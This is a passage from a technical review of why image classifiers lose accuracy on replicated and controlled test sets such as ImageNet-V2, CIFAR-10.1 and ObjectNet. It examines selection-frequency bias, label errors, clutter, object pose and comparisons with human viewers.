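CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up the noun used to find it. The most common noun in the "airplane" class is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of ordinary airliners would have differed from the original. The team kept the 25 most common nouns for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, in their original proportions.

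As in the original process, one researcher then picked suitable pictures, following the instructions given to CIFAR-10's student annotators, and another threw out any that seemed unclear. After they removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 pictures, 2,000 remained. The researchers ran no classifier on the pictures until the collection was complete.

For ImageNet, the team modelled the new test set on the validation set, because nearly all of the validation photographs come from Flickr. They searched Flickr for the name and synonyms of each class, limiting results to photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013. This window opens the day after the final release of the 2012 contest data. They avoided the original years, which would have been a closer match, because ImageNet's organisers might already have used up the good photographs from them. Where a class ran short,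 the team extended the window to July 2014. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might have relied on a network trained on ImageNet and so have favoured pictures that such networks recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged the candidates, as with the original ImageNet. In each grid of 48 pictures, they ticked every photograph that contained the object, whatever else was in it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and its selection frequency is the share of them who ticked it. The grids also included photographs from the original validation set, whose average selection frequency was 71%.

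Selection frequency varies widely between classes. Workers accepted photographs of African elephants 80% to 100% of the time but photographs of nails much less often, because many workers took "nail" to mean a fingernail. The main version of the new test set therefore matches the old selection frequencies class by class. For each class, the team sorted the validation photographs into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new photographs in the same proportions. If half of a class's old photographs were in the top band, five of its ten new ones came from that band.

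Finally, the researchers checked every photograph by eye, in 33 rounds, and replaced those that were wrong, nearly duplicated or visibly unlike the old set. In one round they noticed that about half of the new great white sharks were museum models or statues, and swapped some for live sharks. The checks raised the accuracy of a residual network on the new set by about 4 points, so they can't have caused the drop.

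The team also built two other versions from the same pool of candidates, each with 10,000 photographs. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original validation set across the networks they tested.

| Version | Rule for choosing ten photographs per class | Average selection frequency | Top-1 change | Top-5 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the old photographs of the class | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
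| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest selection frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

"ImageNet-V2" here means the MatchedFrequency version, as it usually does. The labels in all three versions passed the same checks, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest version and the hardest. That gap is about as wide as the accuracy range among all the study's convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet, the 2012 model that made such networks popular. ImageNet's organisers never published how many votes each class required, so no one could repeat their selection rule exactly.

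### How far accuracy fell

The networks in the study date from 2018 or earlier. This selection shows the pattern. Ranks are out of 34 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Old rank → new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
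| Random features, smallest | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |
| PNASNet, large | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 37 → 39 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Recht and colleagues summarise the drops in accuracy as 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. In their full results, the convolutional networks dropped by 10.3 to 13.6 points on ImageNet. A few older classifiers that do not use neural networks dropped less, but they had classified only 21% to 35% of the original test photographs correctly.

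The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, with none moving more than five places on ImageNet or four on CIFAR-10. An engineer who chose a network by its old score would still have chosen a good one, but would have greatly underestimated its error rate on the new test set. For the best ImageNet network, top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. Recht and colleagues equate this drop with about five years of progress, since the winners of the yearly contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014.

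### Chance, over-tuning or different pictures

Three things could separate a score on the old test set S from a score on the new one S′. Let D be the source of all the pictures that the old procedure might have produced, and D′ the same for the new procedure. With A for accuracy, the gap splits exactly:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

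The adaptivity term is the amount by which years of tuning on S have inflated the network's accuracy on S. The distribution term is the effect of any systematic difference between the two procedures, including a tendency to pick harder pictures. The sampling term is chance variation in drawing the new pictures. Nobody can observe A_D or A_{D′}, so the split can't be calculated for a single network, and Recht and colleagues had to argue for the size of each term indirectly.

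Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. With 10,000 photographs, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one point either side of the measured accuracy, and a 99.99% interval at most two. The drops on ImageNet are at least five times the wider of these margins.

Recent, more accurate networks generally lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set than older ones did, and each point gained on the old set went with a little more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against over-tuning, the expected cause of the drop. Over-tuning should have hurt recent networks most, because they came after the longest run of adjustments to the same test pictures.

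Two experiments also suggest that tuning to the original test images explains little of the drop in accuracy. In the first, the team moved ImageNet's validation photographs into the training set, held out other training photographs in their place, and trained a new ResNet-50. They did this five times. Top-5 accuracy on the held-out photographs was between 92.55% and 92.62%, almost the same as the 92.5% on the validation set, compared with 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. If tuning had inflated the validation score, the held-out photographs should have been harder, though engineers' choices may have adapted to those as well. In the second experiment, the team tried 175 combinations of training settings for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, looking for one that suited the new pictures better. The best raised accuracy on them from 85.3% to 85.8%.

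The team considered two possible reasons why so much reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect have limited how much they learned from repeated scoring, as an algorithm called the Ladder does for competitors. Or the networks people actually train may be too similar for tuning to single out one that is good only on the test pictures. These checks would miss over-tuning that raised every network's old score by about the same amount, because the order would not have changed and later networks would not have fallen behind.

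The old CIFAR-10 test set was also slightly too easy, because about 800 of its 10,000 pictures nearly duplicate training pictures, and networks classify almost all of those correctly. Removing them would lower a network's accuracy from 93% to about 92.4%, which accounts for about 0.6 of the 8 or more points by which accuracy dropped.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution term was the main one, and the three versions of ImageNet-V2 support this conclusion. All three used the same source and workers, and changing only the selection rule moved accuracy by 14 points. But MatchedFrequency had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original photographs, 73% against 71%, so by that measure it should have been no harder.

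### How noisy votes can make the new pictures harder

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of a photograph's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that matching photographs on these estimates produces a biased test set, even though the errors average out to zero.

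An invented example shows how. Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph. Each worker ticks a clear one with probability 0.9 and an ambiguous one with probability 0.6. Among 1,000 old test photographs, 800 are clear, because ImageNet's organisers had already filtered them. Among 1,000 unfiltered candidates, only 300 are. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers tick a photograph with true selection frequency s is

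$$P(8 \mid s) = \binom{10}{8} s^{8} (1-s)^{2}$$

which is 19.4% for a clear photograph and 12.1% for an ambiguous one. Suppose also that a classifier is right on 90% of clear photographs and 50% of ambiguous ones, whichever set they come from.

| | Old test photographs | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, all | 800 | 300 |
| Ambiguous, all | 200 | 700 |
| Clear, with eight votes | 155 | 58 |
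| Ambiguous, with eight votes | 24 | 85 |
| Average true selection frequency of those with eight votes | 86% | 72% |
| Classifier's accuracy on those with eight votes | 85% | 66% |

A researcher who matches old and new photographs by votes treats the two eight-vote groups as equally clear. But most of the old group are clear photographs that got slightly fewer votes than usual by chance, while most of the new group are ambiguous photographs that got more. The classifier's accuracy is therefore 19 points lower on the new group, even though its accuracy on each kind of photograph is unchanged. The researcher can't detect the problem from the existing votes, because every photograph in both groups got eight out of ten. Showing the photographs to ten new workers would expose it, since on average they would tick 86% of the old group and 72% of the new one.

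The size of the loss in this example depends on the invented shares. Engstrom and colleagues also derived the effect across all vote counts for a simplified case, in which the true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the candidates follow Beta(α, β), the old test photographs Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers judge each photograph, then the matched set follows the mixture

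$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the new set follows the old distribution, as intended, and 29% follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. The observed average vote share would be 60% in both sets, but the true average of the new set would be only 57%. Forty workers would cut the unfiltered part to 9%, but no finite number of workers would remove it.

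To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph in ImageNet-V2 and in a sample of the old validation set to 40 new workers, mixing the two sets in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, each within 0.1 points. The original figures were 71% and 73%, so the new set had gone from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both figures are much higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record. The workers could not tell which set a photograph came from, so the stricter admission is unlikely to have caused the difference between the sets.

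The bias also shows up in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per photograph, the selected photographs averaged 71% on the votes used to choose them and 69% on the other votes. Using five votes instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected under this explanation.

They then estimated how accurate the networks would be on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the old set. If g(s) is a network's accuracy on new photographs with true selection frequency s, and p₁(s) is the distribution of s among the old photographs, the corrected accuracy is

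$$A_{\text{corrected}} = \int_0^1 g(s)\,p_1(s)\,ds$$

Neither function is directly observable, and three methods of estimating them gave different results. Simple reweighting with the 40 new votes reduced the average gap from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, reduced it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the voting process reduced it to 3.6 (±1.5). By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 points, or about 70% of the drop.

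The exact figure depends on how well the statistical model fits, but Engstrom and colleagues had reasons to expect the first two methods to correct too little. Two effects they left out could shrink the remainder further. Some workers tick more readily than others whatever the picture shows, which adds noise. The old photographs had also passed judging by both the original workers and the later ones, whereas the new photographs had passed only one round. If the two groups of workers read the class definitions differently, the old photographs satisfy both readings. The remaining gap could also contain some over-tuning. After the correction, each point gained on the old set goes with about one point on the new set instead of 1.13, so recent networks no longer have the clear advantage that had counted against over-tuning, though they do not fall behind either.

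The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, because Recht and colleagues matched that set on nouns, which they knew exactly, and took no votes. Its accuracy drops of 3 to 15 points must have another cause, perhaps differences in which pictures the old and new annotators chose to include.

The correction also does not change the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Its photographs are real and their labels have been checked, yet ResNet-50 still misclassifies more than a third of them. The correction does undermine the claim that the new photographs are as clear as the old ones. Recht and colleagues had already suggested that the networks were failing on slightly harder pictures, so the two teams disagree less about the networks than about how closely the new set matches the old one.

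### Are the new pictures harder for people?

If people also did worse on the new pictures, the drop in accuracy would be little evidence of a weakness specific to networks. Recht and colleagues tested whether people did worse on CIFAR-10, using the pictures that the fewest networks had classified correctly. These were about 5% of each set, or 500 old pictures and 115 new ones. Nine graduate students labelled them in random order without knowing which set each came from.

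The students' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% on the old pictures and from 71% to 84% on the new ones. Four students did better on the old set and five on the new, and their average accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the new set. The hardest new pictures were no harder for the students than the hardest old ones. But the test used only 115 new pictures, so each student's confidence interval spans about 15 points or more, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

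Extending the result to ImageNet-V2 requires further evidence, because most people can easily tell a frog from a truck but lack the knowledge to distinguish ImageNet's dog breeds. Selection frequency measures an easier task than naming the class, since a worker who selects a photograph under the heading "Lhasa apso" has been told which breed to look for.

### Wrong labels and several right ones

Mistakes in the labels are another possible explanation, and ImageNet has many. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each proposed label for the validation photographs. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth judgment, because it often drew on expert websites. A statistical method estimated the reliability of each source of judgments and combined them. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and left the other 3,163, about 6% of the set, with none. The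 study introduced "ReaL accuracy", which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of a photograph's labels.

Later work refined this scoring. Expert reviewers for *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) checked labels and merged classes that overlap or contain one another, so that a network would not lose credit for picking the other name for the same thing. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows a rule that Shankar and colleagues recommended in 2020, which discards problematic photographs, accepts any prediction that reviewers marked as correct or unclear, and averages accuracy within each class and then across classes.

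Wrong labels alone would probably make accuracy higher on ImageNet-V2 than on the old validation set. Recht and colleagues removed the mistakes they found in ImageNet-V2, while the old set kept its own, which Volkov's team counted as about 12% of its labels. A perfect classifier would therefore score lower on the old set. Real networks, however, learned from training labels that came from a similar process. If workers regularly mistook one kind of snake for another, a network could learn the mistake and be marked correct for it on the old set but not on the new one. This could account for some of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but the relabelled sets do not by themselves show how much.

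Photographs with several correct labels are a stronger candidate explanation for the drop in accuracy, because top-1 accuracy gives credit for only one label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports new labels for ImageNet-V2, in which 23.85% of the photographs have two labels and 24.03% have more than two. Networks consistently had higher top-1 accuracy on the photographs with a single label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNet-V2 having a larger share of multi-label photographs than the original set.

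A rough calculation suggests that the larger share of photographs with several labels in ImageNet-V2 could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Volkov's team found objects of several classes in about a third of the old validation photographs and nearly half of those in ImageNet-V2. The two figures come from different annotators with different rules, so the difference of about 15 points is uncertain. If a network's top-1 accuracy were 30 points lower on photographs with several labels, the extra photographs would lower its overall accuracy by 0.15 × 30, or 4.5 points. That is a large part of an 11.7-point drop, but the larger share could explain all of it only if accuracy on such photographs were nearly 80 points lower. Photographs with several labels might also be more confusing in ImageNet-V2 than in the old set, which would add to the drop.

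The 4.5 points can't simply be added to the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency, because the two explanations probably overlap. Workers were told to tick a photograph that contained the object, whatever else was in it. But someone scanning 48 small pictures is likely to miss a mouse at the edge of one, so a cluttered desk with a mouse on it would probably get fewer votes than a close-up of a mouse. The figures do not show how large the overlap is.

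### The search for a physical difference

Recht and colleagues say it is unclear which properties of the new photographs cause the drop. They mention object size, unusual poses and filters such as black and white as possibilities for others to investigate. An obvious cause is unlikely because, in their final checks, they removed photographs that were blurry, heavily edited or badly obscured, and those that showed only a small target object. They did so partly because a drop caused by, say, more black-and-white photographs would have taught them little beyond how many such photographs the new set contained.

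They also trained two residual networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test pictures from new ones, using 3,200 pictures for training and 800 for testing. The better network was right 53.1% of the time, with a confidence interval of 49.6% to 56.6%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. They also added about 1,000 of the new pictures to the training set of a VGG network and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on them rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. If the new pictures had shared some distinctive look, training on some of them should have helped more.

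These searches could have missed a faint difference. Two modest networks using 3,200 tiny pictures might miss something that a larger network would find, and an ImageNet photograph has far more room for subtle changes than a CIFAR-10 picture. Nobody has named a physical property that separates the old sets from the new ones, but this does not prove that none exists.

The differences that researchers have measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 are in the share of people who agree that a photograph shows its class and in the number of classes that fit it. An engineer can't read either from a light meter or a lens setting, and both depend on the list of classes as well as on the scene. The validation photograph labelled "computer mouse" has several correct labels only because ImageNet also has classes for desks and keyboards. Without those classes, the same photograph would have fewer correct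 labels.

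## ObjectNet: accuracy when pose, viewpoint and background are varied on purpose

ObjectNet is a test set of household objects that paid workers photographed at home, following instructions for each object's pose, the background and the camera viewpoint. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) found that networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes, more than three times the drop on ImageNet-V2. An analyst could list pose, background and viewpoint as deviations because they have physical names. Estimating how much of the drop each one causes is harder, because the photographs also differ from ImageNet's in ways that nobody controlled.

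### Photographs taken to instructions

Each worker on Mechanical Turk chose an object they owned from a list of ten names. The team did not provide sample pictures because these might have led everyone to pick similar-looking objects. The worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from the usual position to the required one. The box stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object with it.

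For each photograph, software randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera positions (above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 object rotations. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. These choices allow 600 combinations, but a class has only about 160 pictures on average, so most combinations are missing from any one class.

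The team began with 420 kinds of household objects. They dropped 55, mostly because they were hard to move, unsafe to handle or confusing to workers, and another 52 because too few people owned them. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs for the remaining 313 classes. The team checked each one by hand and discarded about 48%. In 23% of cases workers had photographed a picture on a screen, which would have been very easy for networks to classify. The team removed other photographs only if they clearly broke the rules, to avoid favouring pictures that people find easy. For ImageNet-V2, by contrast, selection frequency decided which photographs entered the test set.

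The finished set has 50,000 photographs, as many as ImageNet's validation set. It has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning a network on the photographs. Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide so that anyone can check whether copies have leaked into a training collection, and testers must remove this border.

Most objects are near the centre of the picture and mostly unobstructed, as the team did not set out to make the pictures difficult in every way. Seven people who named the objects were right about 95% of the time, though Barbu and colleagues call this result preliminary.

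ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than pose, viewpoint and background. Its photographs were taken on phones, often in poor indoor light, and show whichever teapot or T-shirt the worker owned. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, where users tend to share clear pictures of a single subject.

### The drop and the three controlled factors

Of the 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet, so networks trained on ImageNet can classify those objects without further training. Barbu and colleagues tested six such networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Top-1 and top-5 accuracy both dropped by 40 to 45 points. The 113 classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of classes does not explain the drop.

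They then examined ResNet-152, which classified 29% of the shared-class pictures correctly. For each class they ranked the rooms by accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes and compared the top rank with the bottom. The gap was 15 points for rooms and, by the same method, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera positions. They conclude that the three factors explain much of the drop, and that accuracy mostly recovers if one keeps only the better-performing conditions.

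The ranking exaggerates these gaps, because some room will come out on top in every class even if rooms make no difference. A shared class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. For a class with 29% accuracy, the measured accuracy in one room varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 points. The best of four such measurements exceeds the worst by about 2σ on average, which is 14 or 15 points. Classes with accuracy close to zero vary less, so the average over all classes would be somewhat lower. Chance could still have produced most of the 15-point gap between rooms. For three camera positions the same calculation gives about 10 points, so the 15 that Barbu and colleagues measured is better evidence of a real effect. Rotations can't be checked this way, because a class has only about three pictures for each of the 50.

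The claim about recovery has the same weakness if the same pictures were used both to pick the best conditions and to measure accuracy in them. Choosing the conditions on half of the pictures and measuring accuracy on the other half would avoid this. The three gaps also do not fully explain the drop, although their sum of 50 points is close to it. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst conditions, whereas the drop is measured under average conditions, which would usually lie about halfway between. Moving from average to best conditions would therefore recover about 25 points, even if the three effects were entirely real and simply added together.

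Rooms are ranked separately for each class, so the best room may be the kitchen for a kettle and the bedroom for a pillow. An engineer therefore can't conclude from the 15 points that any particular room is hazardous.

Barbu and colleagues also made one exception to their licence by retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photographs. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, 45% with sixteen and 50% with 64. They consider this a small gain, since eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on eleven other datasets. They take this as evidence that ObjectNet is hard because of its varied conditions, rather than some peculiarity of the pictures that a network could quickly learn. But the 21-point gain from 64 pictures per class is far more than the half point or less that a VGG network gained from training on CIFAR-10.1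 pictures, so ObjectNet's photographs evidently have something in common that networks can learn.

### Cropping out the object

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had tested networks on whole scenes after training on pictures of mostly single objects. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed regions. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%.

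That gain is partly due to a low starting point. Borji could not obtain the original code, and his networks scored lower on whole photographs than Barbu and colleagues reported, possibly because he did not average predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points relative to their published figures. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports a smaller effect. Its networks gained between 4.3 and 6.9 points of top-1 accuracy with Borji's boxes, leaving aside one entry that duplicates another network's score and is probably a misprint. Those networks received 480-pixel crops from the centre of each photograph, so the objects were probably already larger and the edges of the scene already gone.

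Borji concludes that accuracy is at least 15 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet even after cropping. This is a best-case estimate that assumes cropping would add 30 points to Barbu and colleagues' best results. Using the 10 to 15 points he recovered from their published figures, the remaining gap is 25 to 35 points.

Cropping removes other objects and most of the room, and it also centres and enlarges the target. Touvron and colleagues' work on resolution suggests that size matters, since objects already appear smaller in testing than in training. Borji's results on safety pins also fit this explanation. Nearly all the networks he tested did best on that class, where a person often holds a single pin at about the same distance from the camera.

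*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) describes an experiment that helps to separate these effects. Borji took 1,000 pictures in ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. He trained one copy of ResNet-18 on whole pictures, one on the boxes around the objects, and one on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. He tested each copy on 300 new pictures prepared in the same way as its training pictures.

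| Training and test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 66.9% |
| Box around the object | 78.0% |
| Object cut out along its outline | 80.3% |

The 11-point gain from boxes appeared even though each copy had trained on the kind of picture it was tested on, so clutter or small size hurts a network even after some training on such pictures. However, all three copies had started from ImageNet training, and 700 further pictures may not have been enough to undo its effects. The 2.3-point gain from removing the background inside the box amounts to seven pictures out of 300, which could easily be chance. The boxes covered only a third of the picture on average, so cropping also enlarged the object by about 1.7 times in each direction. The experiment does not separate the effect of this enlargement from that of removing neighbouring objects.

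Object size and the number of objects in view are both physical deviations, since an engineer can measure them in a scene. But some of the loss from clutter comes from the scoring, because top-1 accuracy, as on ImageNet, counts naming another object in the picture as an error. Borji points out that top-5 accuracy only partly solves this, because all five guesses could be other objects that are in the picture. Cropping makes clear which object the model should name, and may raise accuracy for that reason alone.

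While drawing the boxes, Borji also found pictures that would be difficult under any scoring. Some have the wrong label, and in others he could recognise the object only by reading the writing on it. Others show moving fans, a printer in dim light, and socks half hidden by the hand holding them. Motion, lighting and hidden parts could all be listed in a table of deviations, but Barbu and colleagues neither controlled nor recorded them.

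### Rotation on its own

Computer graphics can change an object's pose while keeping everything else the same. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) placed detailed 3D models of 17 ImageNet classes, including a tank, a forklift and a park bench, on two natural backgrounds and a plain grey one. They rotated each model about one axis at a time in two-degree steps, producing 27,540 images, and tested 38 networks on them.

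On average, the networks' accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower for objects in unusual poses than for objects within ten degrees of upright. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for a large network trained with 300 million additional pictures, and the largest was 45.5. Abbas and Deny had chosen objects that ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when upright, which left room for large drops. Networks were least accurate when objects were rotated by around 90 degrees. Even the best network misclassified a cannon at that angle as a harp or a guillotine.

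The background also affected strong and weak networks in opposite ways. Abbas and Deny compared rotating only the object in the plane of the picture with rotating the whole picture. Most of the weaker networks were more accurate when the background stayed upright, probably because they used it as a clue. The best networks were more accurate when the background rotated too, and they improved when it was plain grey. The same mismatch between object and scene can therefore help one network and harm another, so "unusual background" is not a single deviation with a predictable effect.

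Deviations also combine. Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes at once and shrank them, in some pictures almost to the limit of what they could recognise themselves. For most networks, accuracy was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated, small}) \approx P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{small})$$

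If the two effects are independent, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of small ones would be right on about 56% of objects that are both. Each change might look tolerable by itself, so an analyst who considers them one at a time would miss the combined loss.

The drop was much smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower than on ImageNet-V2 pictures of the same ten classes, and four networks trained on very large collections scored nearly the same on both. The workers probably left most objects upright, so walking around a chair gives views from behind but none of its underside. A camera in a tidy warehouse will record similar views. A camera on a rescue robot may also record chairs lying on their backs, so the larger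 drop is a better guide for the robot.

### People, given less time

Nobody could identify some objects from certain views. A jeep seen from directly below, for example, could be almost any car. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, therefore tested people and networks on the same pictures. They used 147 pictures of 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes, with no background. The object was upright in 51 pictures and rotated in 96. The viewer had to choose between two names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

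All 24 people answered with no time limit, taking about two seconds on average. In a separate test, half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise followed each image to interrupt further processing in the brain.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
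| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The classifiers' score of 67.1% is about what a viewer would get by recognising a third of the objects and guessing the rest.

The choice of pictures puts the classifiers at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues included 45 of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and networks tend to fail on the same pictures. On the 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect. The gap between people and classifiers therefore remains on these pictures, but it is about 20 points instead of 30.

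People who had only 40 milliseconds scored about as low as the classifiers but made different mistakes. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, while most people got it right. The classifiers recognised jellyfish, but people found them hard, perhaps because they made out only a shape and colour that would also suit a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more than networks do on an object's overall structure and less on its details. They also suspect that extra time lets signals pass back and forth within the brain, which a classifier that processes each picture in a single pass cannot imitate. The experiment shows that extra time helps people, but it does not establish the reason.

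The three vision-language models at the bottom of the table date from 2024, and there appear to be no results on these pictures for newer models. Gemini's score could reflect real tolerance to rotation, or it could come from its training data, since the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about that data to tell which.

Evidence on models from 2026 comes from a different task. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open vision-language models were right 84.2% of the time when asked whether an object had rotated. On two tests of judging how far it had rotated, they averaged 37.1% and 39.2%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Commercial models did better but had the same weakness. These tests don't measure whether a model can name a rotated object, and a person can recognise an upside-down chair without estimating its angle.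 It is not known whether current models would match Gemini 1.5 Flash on the 147 pictures.

### How much of the drop has a named cause

Adding the separate losses would be misleading, because they overlap and, on Abbas and Deny's evidence, multiply. Their product rule can give a rough estimate instead. ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet, a drop of 40 to 45 points, so its ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes would have been about 72%, which leaves a loss of about 43 points to explain.

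The share of correct answers that stay correct despite clutter and small object size is about 0.70 if Borji's comparison with the published figures is right (29% on whole photographs against roughly 41% on crops), and about 0.88 based on the figures for the smallest BiT network. For rotation and viewpoint, the share is about 0.70 if ObjectNet's poses are as hard as Abbas and Deny's rendered ones, and about 0.93 if they are more like the CO3D views. The table gives the predicted accuracy for each pair of assumptions and how much of the 43 points that pair explains.

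| | Clutter and size, 0.70 | Clutter and size, 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and viewpoint, 0.70 | 35% (37 points) | 44% (28 points) |
| Rotation and viewpoint, 0.93 | 47% (25 points) | 59% (13 points) |

The top row is more plausible, because Barbu and colleagues drew rotations at random and workers had to lay chairs on their sides. Named factors would then explain about two thirds or more of the drop. The estimate combines results from different networks and different pictures, so it could be wrong by ten points in either direction. It also includes, as a physical effect, any gain from cropping that comes from making clear which object the label refers to.

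The unexplained part of the loss probably comes partly from wrong labels, unfamiliar designs of familiar objects, and dim or blurred photographs. Some of it may have no physical cause we can name, since networks lost about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs. Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, camera position and intended rotation for every picture, so someone could test this directly by comparing accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on only the cropped photographs of upright objects seen from the side. Any remaining loss would have to come from something other than clutter, framing, rotation or viewpoint.

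## Whether more accurate models have escaped the drop

Image classifiers have become much more accurate since 2019, but networks that learn only from ImageNet's labels still lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Their accuracy on the new pictures rises so regularly with their accuracy on the old ones that a simple formula predicts one from the other, and the gap is closing slowly. Networks that learn from captioned web pictures have roughly halved the drop on ImageNet-V2, but researchers disagree about how much of that gain is real.

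### The straight line

Recht and colleagues plotted each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against its accuracy on the original validation pictures, and the points lay close to a straight line. In percent, the line is

$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

For a network with 76% accuracy on the original test images, the formula predicts 64% on the new ones. ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on the original images and 63.3% on the new ones, about a point below the prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19. On CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69, so the drop there was much smaller for accurate classifiers than for weak ones.

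The formula breaks down for poor classifiers, because it gives a negative accuracy to any network below 18%. Later studies therefore fit the line to the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}(A) = \ln\frac{A}{1-A} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{logit}(A_{\text{new}}) = w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(A_{\text{old}}) + b$$

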